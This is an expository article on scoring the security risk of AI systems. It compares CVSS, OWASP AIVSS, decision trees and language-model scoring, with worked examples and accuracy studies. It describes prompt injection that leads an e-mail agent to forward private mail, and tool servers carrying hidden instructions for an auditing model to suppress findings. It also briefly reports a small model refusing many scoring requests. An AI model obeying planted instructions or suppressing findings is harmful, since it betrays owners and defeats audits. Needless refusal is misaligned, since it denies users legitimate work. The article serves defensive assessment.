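# Rule-based risk scores and language-model judgement in AI system security assessment

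## The parts of a security risk score and where a language model can enter

A security assessment of an AI system looks for ways an attacker could misuse the system or turn it against its owner. It usually ends in a risk score, which may be a number, a letter grade or a label such as High. The owner uses the score to decide what to repair first, what to block and what to release. For ordinary software, human analysts have long produced such scores by answering a fixed list of questions and putting the answers into a formula. Language models can now do much of the reading and judging this work requires. Builders of assessment tools have made very different choices about whether the models should also set the score.

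### What assessors examine and how owners use the score

A security assessment can examine a language model itself, whose safety training an attacker may try to bypass with prompts, or an agent, a model that uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Agents load *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular tasks. They also use *tool servers*, programs that let them read files, query databases or run commands, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Models and agents run on ordinary hosting software, which has ordinary faults, such as a server that anyone on the internet can use without a password. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that covers all of these, and argue that no single detection method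 suits them all.

Several bodies publish scoring schemes for AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs RiskRubric, which gives AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) reports that the grades have proved useful in buying, deploying and governing AI, and announces an extension to tool servers and agents. The software-security foundation OWASP publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adds factors about agents to an older score for software flaws. Its implementation guide covers release gates, the checkpoints a product must pass before it ships. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current draft to 19 March 2026.

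A company might use an agent to read and answer its e-mail. The agent has access to the mailbox and can send messages without asking anyone. An outsider could e-mail the company and hide instructions in text that a human reader would overlook. The agent might then follow them as if they came from its owner and forward private mail to the outsider. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, because the hostile instructions arrive inside material the agent has to process. In scoring, the weakness is one *finding*, which is a single security concern that an assessor has recorded about the system.

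### Five steps from evidence to record

Turning that finding into a score takes five steps: gathering evidence, choosing factor values, computing the score, explaining it and keeping the record. Many tools combine some of these steps, so it is hard to tell which step caused an error.

Evidence comes first. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds, and the weakness determines which kind an assessor needs. Signature evidence is a pattern visible from outside, such as a version number on a list of vulnerable releases. Semantic evidence comes from reading and understanding code or text, behavioural evidence from interacting with the running system, and statistical evidence from many repeated attempts. For the e-mail agent, the configuration shows that the agent *can* send mail without approval, but only a test shows that it obeys a stranger's hidden instructions. The assessor might send it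 a message with such an instruction and a harmless marker, then check what mail the agent sends. Yang and colleagues have a sensible rule for such tests on tool servers, which is to judge the result and ignore the input. The assessor wrote the hostile message, so only a forwarded e-mail proves that the attack can work. Many more attempts would show how often it does.

Next the assessor chooses values for a set of factors. A *factor* is one question with a fixed list of permitted answers, and the full set of answers for one finding is its *vector*. The best-known set belongs to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws, which a US non-profit named FIRST maintains. The base score in version 3.1 has eight factors:

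- Four concern the attack: where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a victim has to do something.
- One, Scope, asks whether the damage reaches beyond the authority of the vulnerable component.
- Three rate the harm to confidentiality, to integrity (whether data stay correct) and to availability.

Each factor has two to four permitted values, which makes 2,592 possible vectors. The specification defines every value, and those definitions can differ from everyday usage, but some choices are still hard. If the e-mail agent leaks the mailbox, two assessors with the same evidence may give Scope different values. One may say that the damage has spread from the agent to a separate mail system, and the other that the mailbox was within the agent's authority all along.

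Computing the score leaves no room for judgement. CVSS attaches a fixed weight to each value, and a fixed formula combines the weights into a number from 0 to 10. Software that does this is a *rule engine*, and it always gives the same score for the same values. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, wrote their own CVSS calculator, which matched the official scores of all 86,870 published flaws they checked. So if two assessors give the same flaw different CVSS scores, either they chose different values or one of them made an arithmetic mistake.

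The number then falls into one of four *severity bands*. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, one of at least 7.0 but below 9.0 is High, and one of at least 4.0 but below 7.0 is Medium. Anything lower is Low, except that a score of zero has a separate label, None.

CVSS rates severity, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that it is "not a measure of risk". The eight base factors describe the flaw itself. Other groups of factors cover conditions that change over time and the circumstances of a particular organisation, but many published scores leave them out. The same flaw in an e-mail agent would matter far more at a law firm than at a company whose mailbox holds only newsletters.

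Explaining the score means telling the people who must act on it which evidence and values produced it. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) criticises earlier research on automated CVSS assessment for concentrating on predicting the right label and overlooking the evidence that would justify it. The last step is to keep a record, or *score trace*, of the evidence, factor values, rules and arithmetic. Without this record, a system owner whose score has changed since last year cannot tell whether the system changed, an assessor judged it differently or somebody revised the formula.

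### The shortage of human scorers

People have traditionally done the second step for software flaws, but there are no longer enough of them. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists publicly known flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. Its analysts used to aim to add details such as a CVSS score to every entry, but NIST dropped that goal on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). The database still lists every flaw, but NIST now schedules only priority entries for analysis and marks the rest "lowest priority". According to Dixit and colleagues' summary of the criteria, NIST prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a presidential order classes as critical.

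NIST made the change because of the growing number of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST's analysts worked through almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already supplied one, which leaves many entries without a second assessment.

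Users can e-mail NIST to ask it to analyse a particular entry. Otherwise they must rely on the submitter's score, if there is one, or produce their own. Companies that pay outside researchers to report flaws have a similar problem. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Narratives Mislead* that reports arrive faster than vendors can sort them. The gap is probably wider for AI products because, as Yang and colleagues find, much of the software is too new to appear in the established databases. NIST says it is developing automated systems but does not say whether they will use language models.

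### Four ways to divide the work

Automating an assessment leaves open which steps a language model should take over. Most of the options fall into four designs, which differ mainly in who or what sets the factor values and the score.

| Design | Factor values | Score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules throughout | Rules | Formula | List of the rules and values that applied |
| Direct model scoring | Model, or none at all | Model | Model |
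| Split scoring | Model | Formula | Vector, often with the model's reasons |
| Explanation-only | Rules | Formula | Model |

Some risk scores use rules at every step. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scores an agent from six inputs: its autonomy, the most dangerous tool it holds, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outsiders, whether its memory persists, and weaknesses in governance such as missing logs or approval steps. The e-mail agent would do badly on several of these before anyone tested it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) scores tool servers in a similar way, adding up weighted evidence of capabilities such as file access and mapping the total to a risk level. Rules are fast and cheap to run, and anyone can recompute the result. *AgenticVM* (2026), a system for managing software flaws, uses rules to filter out irrelevant findings on the grounds that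 operational trust depends on transparent and repeatable logic. But someone has to foresee each danger and write a rule for it. *AgentRiskBOM* presents its score only as a way to sort agents before expert review.

In **direct model scoring**, a language model reads the evidence and assigns the score or severity band itself. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with files and tools, gives a model the record of what an agent did and asks for a harm score with supporting evidence. It instructs the model to score a dangerous attempt even if the attempt failed. In AI-Infra-Guard, a model also rates the severity of problems it finds in skills and tool servers, though the product uses fixed rules for hosting software. The argument for this design is that the meaning of evidence often depends on context. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a skill that reads a file of passwords and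 settings may be legitimate in a tool for managing configurations but suspicious in an unrelated one. *AgentCanary* (2026) similarly argues that the records of agents at work are long, draw on many sources and vary too much for purely rule-based evaluation. The drawback is that the score has no separate calculation behind it. The same model produces both the score and the stated reason, so the reason is a weak check.

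In **split scoring**, the model chooses the factor values and code does the rest. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a finance paper, states the principle as "Predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human." In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), two prediction components supply four CVSS values each. A program rejects any vector with a missing or impermissible value and applies the official formula to the rest. *AgenticVM* uses a small language model to fill in CVSS values missing from published records, and can send low-confidence cases to a person. This design uses the model's ability to read messy reports but avoids its arithmetic mistakes, and a reviewer can challenge one factor without reopening the whole judgement. However, the formula cannot correct a wrong factor value, so a misreading still produces an exact-looking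 score.

In an explanation-only design, the most restrictive kind, the score is final before the language model starts. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) describes a system of this kind for payment fraud. Its score comes from a trained statistical model rather than the rule engine of a pure explanation-only design, but the language model still enters only after scoring. Ordinary software finds similar past payments with clearly different scores and calculates what contributed to the difference. The language model uses this evidence to write an explanation for an analyst, and a program checks the explanation against the evidence.

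Security gives designers a particular reason to limit the model to writing the explanation, because the material under assessment may come from an attacker. Yang and colleagues warn that a skill or a tool server can contain instructions for the auditing model to suppress a finding. A model that only writes the explanation cannot lower the score, whatever it reads. The drawback is that rules must handle every earlier step, including those that require understanding language.

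### Repeatable, valid and explainable

People often praise a scoring system as "reliable" or "objective" without saying which of three properties they mean. *Repeatability* is how often the same scorer gives the same result for the same input. *Validity* is how well the score matches the risk it is meant to measure. Researchers usually test it by comparing scores with expert labels. *Explainability* is whether a reader can see how the evidence led to the score.

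A scorer can be repeatable and explainable without being accurate. Feng and colleagues collected 240 reports of software flaws for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a CVSS vector. As a baseline, they used a rule that rates every report Medium, whatever it contains. The rule is perfectly repeatable, and that description explains its ratings completely and truthfully, but it is correct for only 94 of the 240 reports (39.17%).

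When a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, the NVD's stated policy is to assume the worst on every factor, which produces a score of 10.0. Two analysts who follow this policy will always agree, but their score may be far too high if the flaw turns out to be minor. The policy is defensible as caution, but it conflicts with Feng and colleagues' reading of the CVSS specification, which treats missing information as unknown. A language model that assumes the worst would therefore look correct under the NVD's policy and mistaken under Feng and colleagues' reading, so any figure for validity depends on whose labels the tester used.

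Explainability does not guarantee validity either. Dou and Cao say that their automatic check establishes consistency with the recorded evidence but leaves open whether the diagnosis is correct in business terms. A faithful explanation of a bad score is still useful because it lets a reviewer find the bad input, but a reader can easily mistake it for support for the score.

RiskRubric's conditions for the companies that will run its tests cover the three unevenly. As Catteddu lists them, a company's scanner must give stable scores when it tests the same target again, which is repeatability. The company must also keep the raw test material and declare which version of the method it follows, which helps anyone who wants to reconstruct a score. None of the listed conditions requires scores to agree with expert judgement or later incidents. RiskRubric will also publish a confidence index based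 on how many different scanners contributed to a score, but several scanners can miss the same problem.

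## How a rule engine turns factor values into a score

Once assessors have chosen factor values for the e-mail agent, the rule engine calculates its score with a fixed formula. The formula also depends on judgement, because its designers had to decide which factors to include, how much weight to give each one and where the severity bands begin. AIVSS is convenient to examine because OWASP publishes the full version 0.8 calculation with ten worked examples.

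### Ten factors on top of a CVSS score

AIVSS takes the CVSS score as a base and adds an uplift for what the agent can do, on the premise that a technical flaw does more damage in an agent than in passive software. OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field. A reporting tool with this flaw might have a CVSS score of 8.0. An agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what the records mean and e-mail them to a competitor.

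The base must come from CVSS 4.0, the successor to version 3.1. The newer version drops the Scope factor, over which assessors of the e-mail agent might disagree, and rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It also replaces version 3.1's formula with a table. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains that the factor values reduce to a six-digit code, which software uses to look up one of 270 pre-computed scores. The paper also points out that CVSS leaves out how easily someone can hijack an agent's instructions and how much more dangerous two skills become in combination.

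The ten AIVSS factors are meant to fill such gaps. Each factor is 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is limited, and 1 if it is fully present.

| Factor | 0 means | 1 means | E-mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 1: sends mail without approval |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5: reads and sends, in one mailbox only |
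| Language | Only structured inputs control it | Plain language drives its plans and tool use | 1: acts on what messages say |
| Context | It takes no account of its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5: considers only the current correspondence |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same action | Actions vary widely and guardrails are weak | 1: may treat identical messages differently |
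| Opacity | Logs allow full tracing | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5: logs show what it sent but not why |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 1: keeps notes on past correspondence |
| Identity | One fixed account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0.5: can send from two shared addresses |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It belongs to a complex network of agents | 0.5: passes appointments to a calendar agent |
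| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or write and run code | 0: cannot change its own settings |

The ten values add up to 6.5. Some of the details are invented to complete the example, and the value for Persistence assumes a long-term memory that an assessor could not always confirm. Assessors could also interpret the definitions differently. In one of OWASP's own examples, an insider plants false documents in the database that a public-relations agent consults. OWASP gives that agent a full 1 for Self-modification, although it only retrieves the documents.

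Designers differ in the factors they choose. The benchmark of agent skills, for instance, rates whether anyone can undo a skill's effects, but AIVSS has no such factor. It would be relevant to the e-mail agent, whose owner cannot recall a message once an outsider has read it.

### From factor values to a severity band

Two equations turn the values into a score:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

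score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the base and the top of the scale. The factor sum determines how much of this gap the agent's abilities fill. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents are often ordinary text that anyone can reuse, and because AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

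The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, which is the default, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. Suppose that the e-mail agent's flaw has a CVSS base of 6.0, that a test has shown the attack to work, and that a filter catches some hidden instructions but nobody has tried it against a determined attacker. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The gap is 10 − 6.0 = 4.0.
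2. The uplift is 4.0 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.522.
3. The score before mitigation is 6.0 + 2.522 = 8.522.
4. Partial mitigation gives 8.522 × 0.83 = 7.07326, which rounds to 7.1.

AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, so 7.1 is High. The other mitigation levels give different results:

| Protection | Mitigation factor | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 1.00 | 8.5 | High |
| Partial | 0.83 | 7.1 | High |
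| Strong | 0.67 | 5.7 | Medium |

The owner can use the four steps to see exactly what each input contributed to the 7.1, and can work backwards to find what would lower the band. With partial mitigation, the factor sum has to fall below about 6.12. Factor values move in steps of half a point, so a sum of 6.0 is enough and gives a score of 6.9. The owner can reach Medium by lowering any one of the nine non-zero factors by half a point, either by clearing the agent's memory after each session or by logging the reasons for each action, for example. A language model could suggest the same changes, but the owner needs a formula to calculate whether they are enough.

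Half a point on one factor changes this score by only 0.16, but the margin is so narrow that an assessor who chose one value differently could have reported Medium. A factor's effect also depends on the base. Without mitigation, half a point adds 0.38 to the score of a finding with a base of 2.1 but only 0.03 to one with a base of 9.4.

When the base is low and the uplift large, OWASP advises owners to restrict the agent, because patching the flaw will barely lower the score. Even if a repair brought the e-mail agent's base down to zero, the formula without mitigation would still give 10 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 6.3, which is Medium. A sensible assessor would close the finding at that point, but a rule engine would keep scoring it because the published procedure has no step for stopping when the base is zero.

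### How mitigation limits the scale

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, which cannot exceed 10 before mitigation. Strong mitigation therefore limits every finding to 6.7 or less, so none can be High or Critical. Partial mitigation limits findings to 8.3, so none can be Critical. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, a stranger takes control of an internet-facing agent that can generate and run code inside a company. The base score is 9.4 and the final score is 9.9. With strong mitigation, the final score would be 6.6, and the agent would pass a release gate that stops only High and Critical findings.

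A score can also fall below the CVSS base, which OWASP describes as the floor. The e-mail agent, for example, has a base of 6.0 but scores 5.7 with strong mitigation. The low score may be reasonable, since strong mitigation by definition means that somebody has validated the protection and that it holds under real conditions, but it also means the base is not a floor. OWASP could make it one by applying the mitigation factor only to the uplift, which would give the e-mail agent 8.1 with partial mitigation and 7.7 with strong. The drawback is that even a control that blocked the attack completely could not bring the score below 6.0.

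The three-way choice of mitigation level has a large effect on the score. Going from no mitigation to strong mitigation lowers the e-mail agent's score by 2.8 points, while changing all ten agent factors from absent to fully present changes its unmitigated score by only 3.9 points.

OWASP set the value of 0.67 by consensus, on the view that no protection can remove all the risk an agent adds. It calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work. Incident data may not show how well they work, because a low count can mean good protection or a weak threat. The same ambiguity affects OWASP's separate ranking of risks in language-model applications. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes made up 75% of that ranking and data from 6,639 real incidents made up the other 25%, the first time incidents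 had counted. Prompt injection stayed in first place even though the databases contain few cases of it. OWASP attributes this shortage to companies working so hard to block the attack that few successes become public.

### Adding values that have an order but no size

The three factor values are ordinal, meaning they have a clear order, but nothing establishes that a limited ability is half as dangerous as a full one, or that full Autonomy is as dangerous as full Opacity. OWASP warns that finished AIVSS scores are not evenly spaced measurements, and tells assessors not to average them across findings because the result would be meaningless. Yet every AIVSS score depends on the factor sum divided by ten, which is itself an average of ten ordinal values.

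This can change a severity band. If OWASP had assigned 0.4 to the middle value, the three values would still be in the same order, but the e-mail agent's sum would be 6.0 and its band Medium, because it has four factors at 1 and five at the middle value.

Adding also discards information about which factors are high. Ten factors with three values each allow 59,049 combinations but only 21 different sums, and 4,740 of those combinations share the e-mail agent's sum of 6.5. Two agents with this sum get the same score if their base and multipliers also match. One could run a company's cloud systems unsupervised, while the other could only read data and need approval for every action, but have high values on the other eight factors.

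OWASP asks readers to go by the severity band and ignore decimals within it. This is sound advice for 9.4 and 9.7, which are both Critical, but it does not help near a boundary. The e-mail agent's score is 7.1, whereas 6.9 would be Medium, and that difference may determine whether anyone repairs the flaw.

### Risk matrices and the case for simple formulas

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, made a more general criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood category with a severity category to give a rating. Cox showed that such grids can give very different risks the same rating, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

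A simple grid can rate a smaller risk as worse than a larger one. Suppose it counts any probability above 50% as high and any loss above half of a company's assets as high. A hazard with a 49% chance of destroying 49% of the assets is low on both counts, though its expected loss is 24% of the assets. A hazard with a 90% chance of destroying 10% is high on one count and gets the worse rating, though its expected loss is only 9%. Cox found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. AIVSS is a formula with many more possible outputs than a small grid, but it also starts from coarse categories and ends in bands.

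The best reply comes from psychologists' comparisons of simple formulas with expert judgement. Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty of these in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), on questions such as how students would perform or whether parolees would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formulas did as well as the experts or better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can beat experts even if nobody has fitted its weights to data, and that adding up relevant measurements with equal weights often works well. Experts are good at knowing what to look for, but they combine the information inconsistently.

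Cox compared matrices with the true size of a risk, which security assessors seldom know, while Dawes compared simple formulas with expert judgement, which is usually the real alternative. Dawes's evidence suggests that the equal weights in AIVSS are a minor problem. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses unequal weights to score jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It gives 30% each to how well a jailbreak adapts to other subjects and to the quality of the output, 25% to the share of vendors affected and 15% to the share of models. Its worked example scores 6.95, compared with 6.92 under equal weights.

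But Dawes's argument depends on conditions that AIVSS may not meet. Higher values of every factor have to mean higher risk, and for Non-determinism they may not. An attack on an unpredictable agent may succeed only some of the time, while the same attack would succeed every time on a fully predictable agent with the same flaw. Dawes also had outcomes, such as students' grades, to check the formulas against, and measured success by how closely predictions followed outcomes over the whole range. AIVSS has no comparable record of outcomes yet, and its users base decisions on sharp boundaries between score bands.

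The research on equal weights also covers only addition, while AIVSS also multiplies. Changing how a formula combines its parts can matter far more than changing the weights. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used AIVSS version 0.5 to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for agents that buy things on a person's behalf. In that version, as the paper gives it, the score is the average of the CVSS base and the factor sum, multiplied by the threat and mitigation values. In one of the threats, an agent reuses a payment authorisation that the buyer meant for a single purchase. This threat has a base of 8.9 and, when a single agent does the shopping, a factor sum of 4.0, and it scores 6.3 (Medium). With the same inputs, version 0.8 gives 9.3 (Critical). The change of formula accounts for the whole increase, though the comparison is approximate because the two versions have slightly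 different factor lists.

For the e-mail agent without mitigation, the old formula gives 6.1 and the new one 8.5. The change was probably an improvement, because averaging could give a serious flaw a score far below its CVSS score just because the agent had few special abilities. But an owner who compared last year's score with this year's would see a steep rise in apparent risk even if the agent had not changed.

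### Decision trees and stopping rules

Designers can avoid most of these problems by not using arithmetic. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a decision tree that leads from a few answers to an action. In the version for software suppliers, the questions are whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, how much control it gives and whether it threatens public safety. The actions range from deferring the repair to making it immediately.

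The designers of a decision tree choose an action for each combination of answers, so nobody has to decide whether a limited ability is worth 0.5 or 0.4. A critic can point to the combination that seems wrong. A law firm could write its own tree, in which a working attack on a confidential mailbox always requires immediate repair.

A decision tree has to be small for people to review every combination of answers. The four supplier questions have 36 combinations, whereas a complete tree for the ten AIVSS factors would need 59,049. One different answer can change the action, and a tree does not rank findings that lead to the same action. OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents that would turn AIVSS bands into repair decisions. A tree that takes the band as an input would inherit any error in the AIVSS formula.

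Some newer schemes still add up factor scores but also apply rules to the result. One example is Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the jailbreak takes attackers no further than their existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0. Otherwise, people may raise the computed level but not lower it.

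The draft illustrates the stopping rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would get level 0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a similar draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum's draft adds up four ratings, each from 0 to 3, and the rating for capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

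AIVSS could adopt similar rules. A rule that ended the calculation when the base score is zero would prevent a repaired flaw from scoring 6.3, and one that kept the result from falling below the base score would enforce OWASP's floor. Anthropic's ban on lowering a level protects against pressure to play down a problem, but it also prevents people from correcting a score that is too high.

### Whether scores can tell attacks on language models apart

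A score helps set priorities only if it separates serious attacks from minor ones. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether older systems could do this. They collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types such as prompt injection and the poisoning of training data. They scored every attack with CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology (which combines likelihood and impact) and DREAD, which originated at Microsoft. They had three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, choose the factor values, then averaged the answers and reviewed the reasoning.

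The scores varied little between attacks, though scoring systems with more general factors distinguished them somewhat better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the older factors do not suit these attacks. A jailbreak may get a model to produce forbidden text without exposing any data or interrupting any service, so the CVSS impact factors have little to measure.

The study is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. The 56 attacks may have been about equally serious, and averaging three answers removes some variation before anyone measures it. Nobody had yet assessed the attacks independently, so the study could not show that their scores should have differed more. To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the AI systems score nine older software flaws with published values. The systems matched the full CVSS vector for seven flaws but the full set of SSVC answers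 for only one, and they may have seen the published CVSS vectors in training.

A threat's severity rating can depend heavily on the scoring system. A later paper, *LLM in the Middle* (2025), scored one set of threats with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology. The OWASP method usually gave the higher severity and rated six threats Critical, while CVSS rated none Critical. The OWASP method has a finer scale for impact and includes factors that CVSS lacks, such as the attacker's motive. The comparison does not establish which system is closer to the real risk.

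It is also unclear whether AIVSS separates findings any better than CVSS. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall in all four severity bands. The AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with three findings rated High and seven Critical. High scores are expected here because all the examples illustrate major risks and assume no mitigation. But a formula that can only add to the base score, and that assumes no mitigation by default, will tend to push findings towards the top of the scale.

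In December 2025, OWASP also surveyed contributors about the severity of its ten core risks. The contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the top three, but its worked example has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, near the bottom, but the worked example for that risk scores 9.4. The survey isn't a fair test of the scores because it covered broad categories rather than individual scenarios, but it provides no evidence that the formula reproduces expert priorities.

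In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue that CVSS can still distinguish attacks if assessors apply it to whole attack paths. They modelled a healthcare assistant and three goals an attacker might have: interfering with treatment, stealing patient records and cutting off access. For each goal, they drew a tree of the steps that lead to it. They scored each step using the part of CVSS 3.1 that measures how easy an attack is, with values borrowed from similar known flaws. They then used the score of the easiest step where the attacker can choose between steps, and that of the hardest where the attacker needs all of them. They scored harm only once, at the goal.

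In a simplified example, the attacker has two ways to reach the channel that carries prompts to the model, with ease scores of 2.8 and 1.6. This stage gets the score of the easier one, 2.8. The prompt injection that follows is harder, with a score of 2.1, so the whole path gets 2.1. Adding 3.6 for the harm gives 5.7, which is rated Medium. A defence changes the factor values of particular steps. For instance, requiring a person to review an action makes that step harder. The owner can then recalculate the path to see whether the defence is worth its cost.

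This method puts prompt injection in the context where it does harm, but its rules for combining steps are open to question. Because only the hardest step counts, a path with ten difficult steps can score the same as a path with one. The method also rates the final step as harder if at least half of the ways to reach it are complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to treat a tie as complex, but this has the opposite effect on a security score, because a harder attack means a lower risk. In their example, there are two easy ways in and the owner secures one. That creates a tie, and with the standard CVSS weights the ease of the final step drops from 2.8 to 1.6, although the attacker can still use the other way in.

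## How language models err when they assign severity themselves

To study how models err when they score severity directly, researchers have them rate flaws that people have already rated and compare the two sets of ratings. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. A model that overrated and underrated flaws equally often would make the order of an owner's repair queue less reliable, but one that overrates minor flaws puts them ahead of serious ones.

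### Accuracy on 240 bug-bounty reports

In their October 2026 test, Feng and colleagues used 240 reports that had agreed vectors. The reports came from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report flaws for a reward. The largest group, 69 reports, concerned cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Based on their vectors, 43 reports were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium and 25 Low, and one scored zero.

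The eight models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, a large and a small version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, and three other small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). All of them were old by late 2026, as the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The small models are still relevant because a vendor can run them on its own computers. Vendors hesitate to send undisclosed reports to an outside service because the reports describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

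Feng and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest told the model it was a security expert and asked for a CVSS score. Another also asked it to work through the factors step by step. The other two added one worked example, one with the step-by-step instructions and one without. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, so it received only the two prompts without those instructions. That made 30 combinations of model and prompt.

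The best result placed 119 reports (49.58%) in the right severity band. GPT-4o reached it with step-by-step instructions, and the large LLaMA model with both the instructions and an example. Rating every report Medium would have got only 25 fewer right. An older technique that counts words and feeds the counts to decision trees got 103 right. The models' lead over that technique is barely larger than the statistical uncertainty of about six percentage points either way.

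Better prompts did little for the large models. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 44.58% and 49.58%, and adding an example lowered it by about four points. Small models improved much more with an example, mainly because they then answered the question. With the plainest prompt, the small LLaMA model refused 70 of the 240 reports, and Mistral-7B answered a different question 116 times. Feng and colleagues also trained the small models on 4,041 other reports, which raised the best of them to 56.25%. That figure is optimistic because they chose the training set-up using results on the same 240 reports.

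Most of the errors overstated severity. Every combination scored at least 45.4% of the reports above the agreed score, and the worst did so for 91.0%. No combination scored more than 47.9% of the reports too low. The combination that reached 47.9% must have erred almost equally in both directions, so the upward lean is strong but not universal. Depending on the combination, 5.0% to 41.6% of the ratings were at least two bands away from the agreed one, as when a model rates a Low flaw High. Even the most accurate combination missed the agreed score by 1.58 points on average.

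Most errors came from how the models read the reports, but some were simple arithmetic mistakes. Dixit and colleagues saw the same arithmetic problem in a small model, whose written score matched the one calculated from its own vector in only 3.4% of cases.

Small models do no better when they read code. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, asked models to score flaws from snippets of at most 300 characters. The most reliable small model that a company could run itself had a mean squared error of about 7, or a typical error of about 2.6 points. That is enough to move a flaw from the middle of the Medium band into High or Low.

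### Three misreadings that raise the score

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on four reports, three chosen at random and the one with a score of zero. They found three misreadings that each raise the score.

Models treat possible harm as demonstrated harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files on a server, and added that the attacker could, for example, plant a login key or a hidden control page. The agreed vector rates the harm to confidentiality as None, since the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable rating chose High. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data. Bug-bounty reports make this error more likely because researchers usually earn more for more severe flaws, which encourages them to describe the worst that might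 follow.

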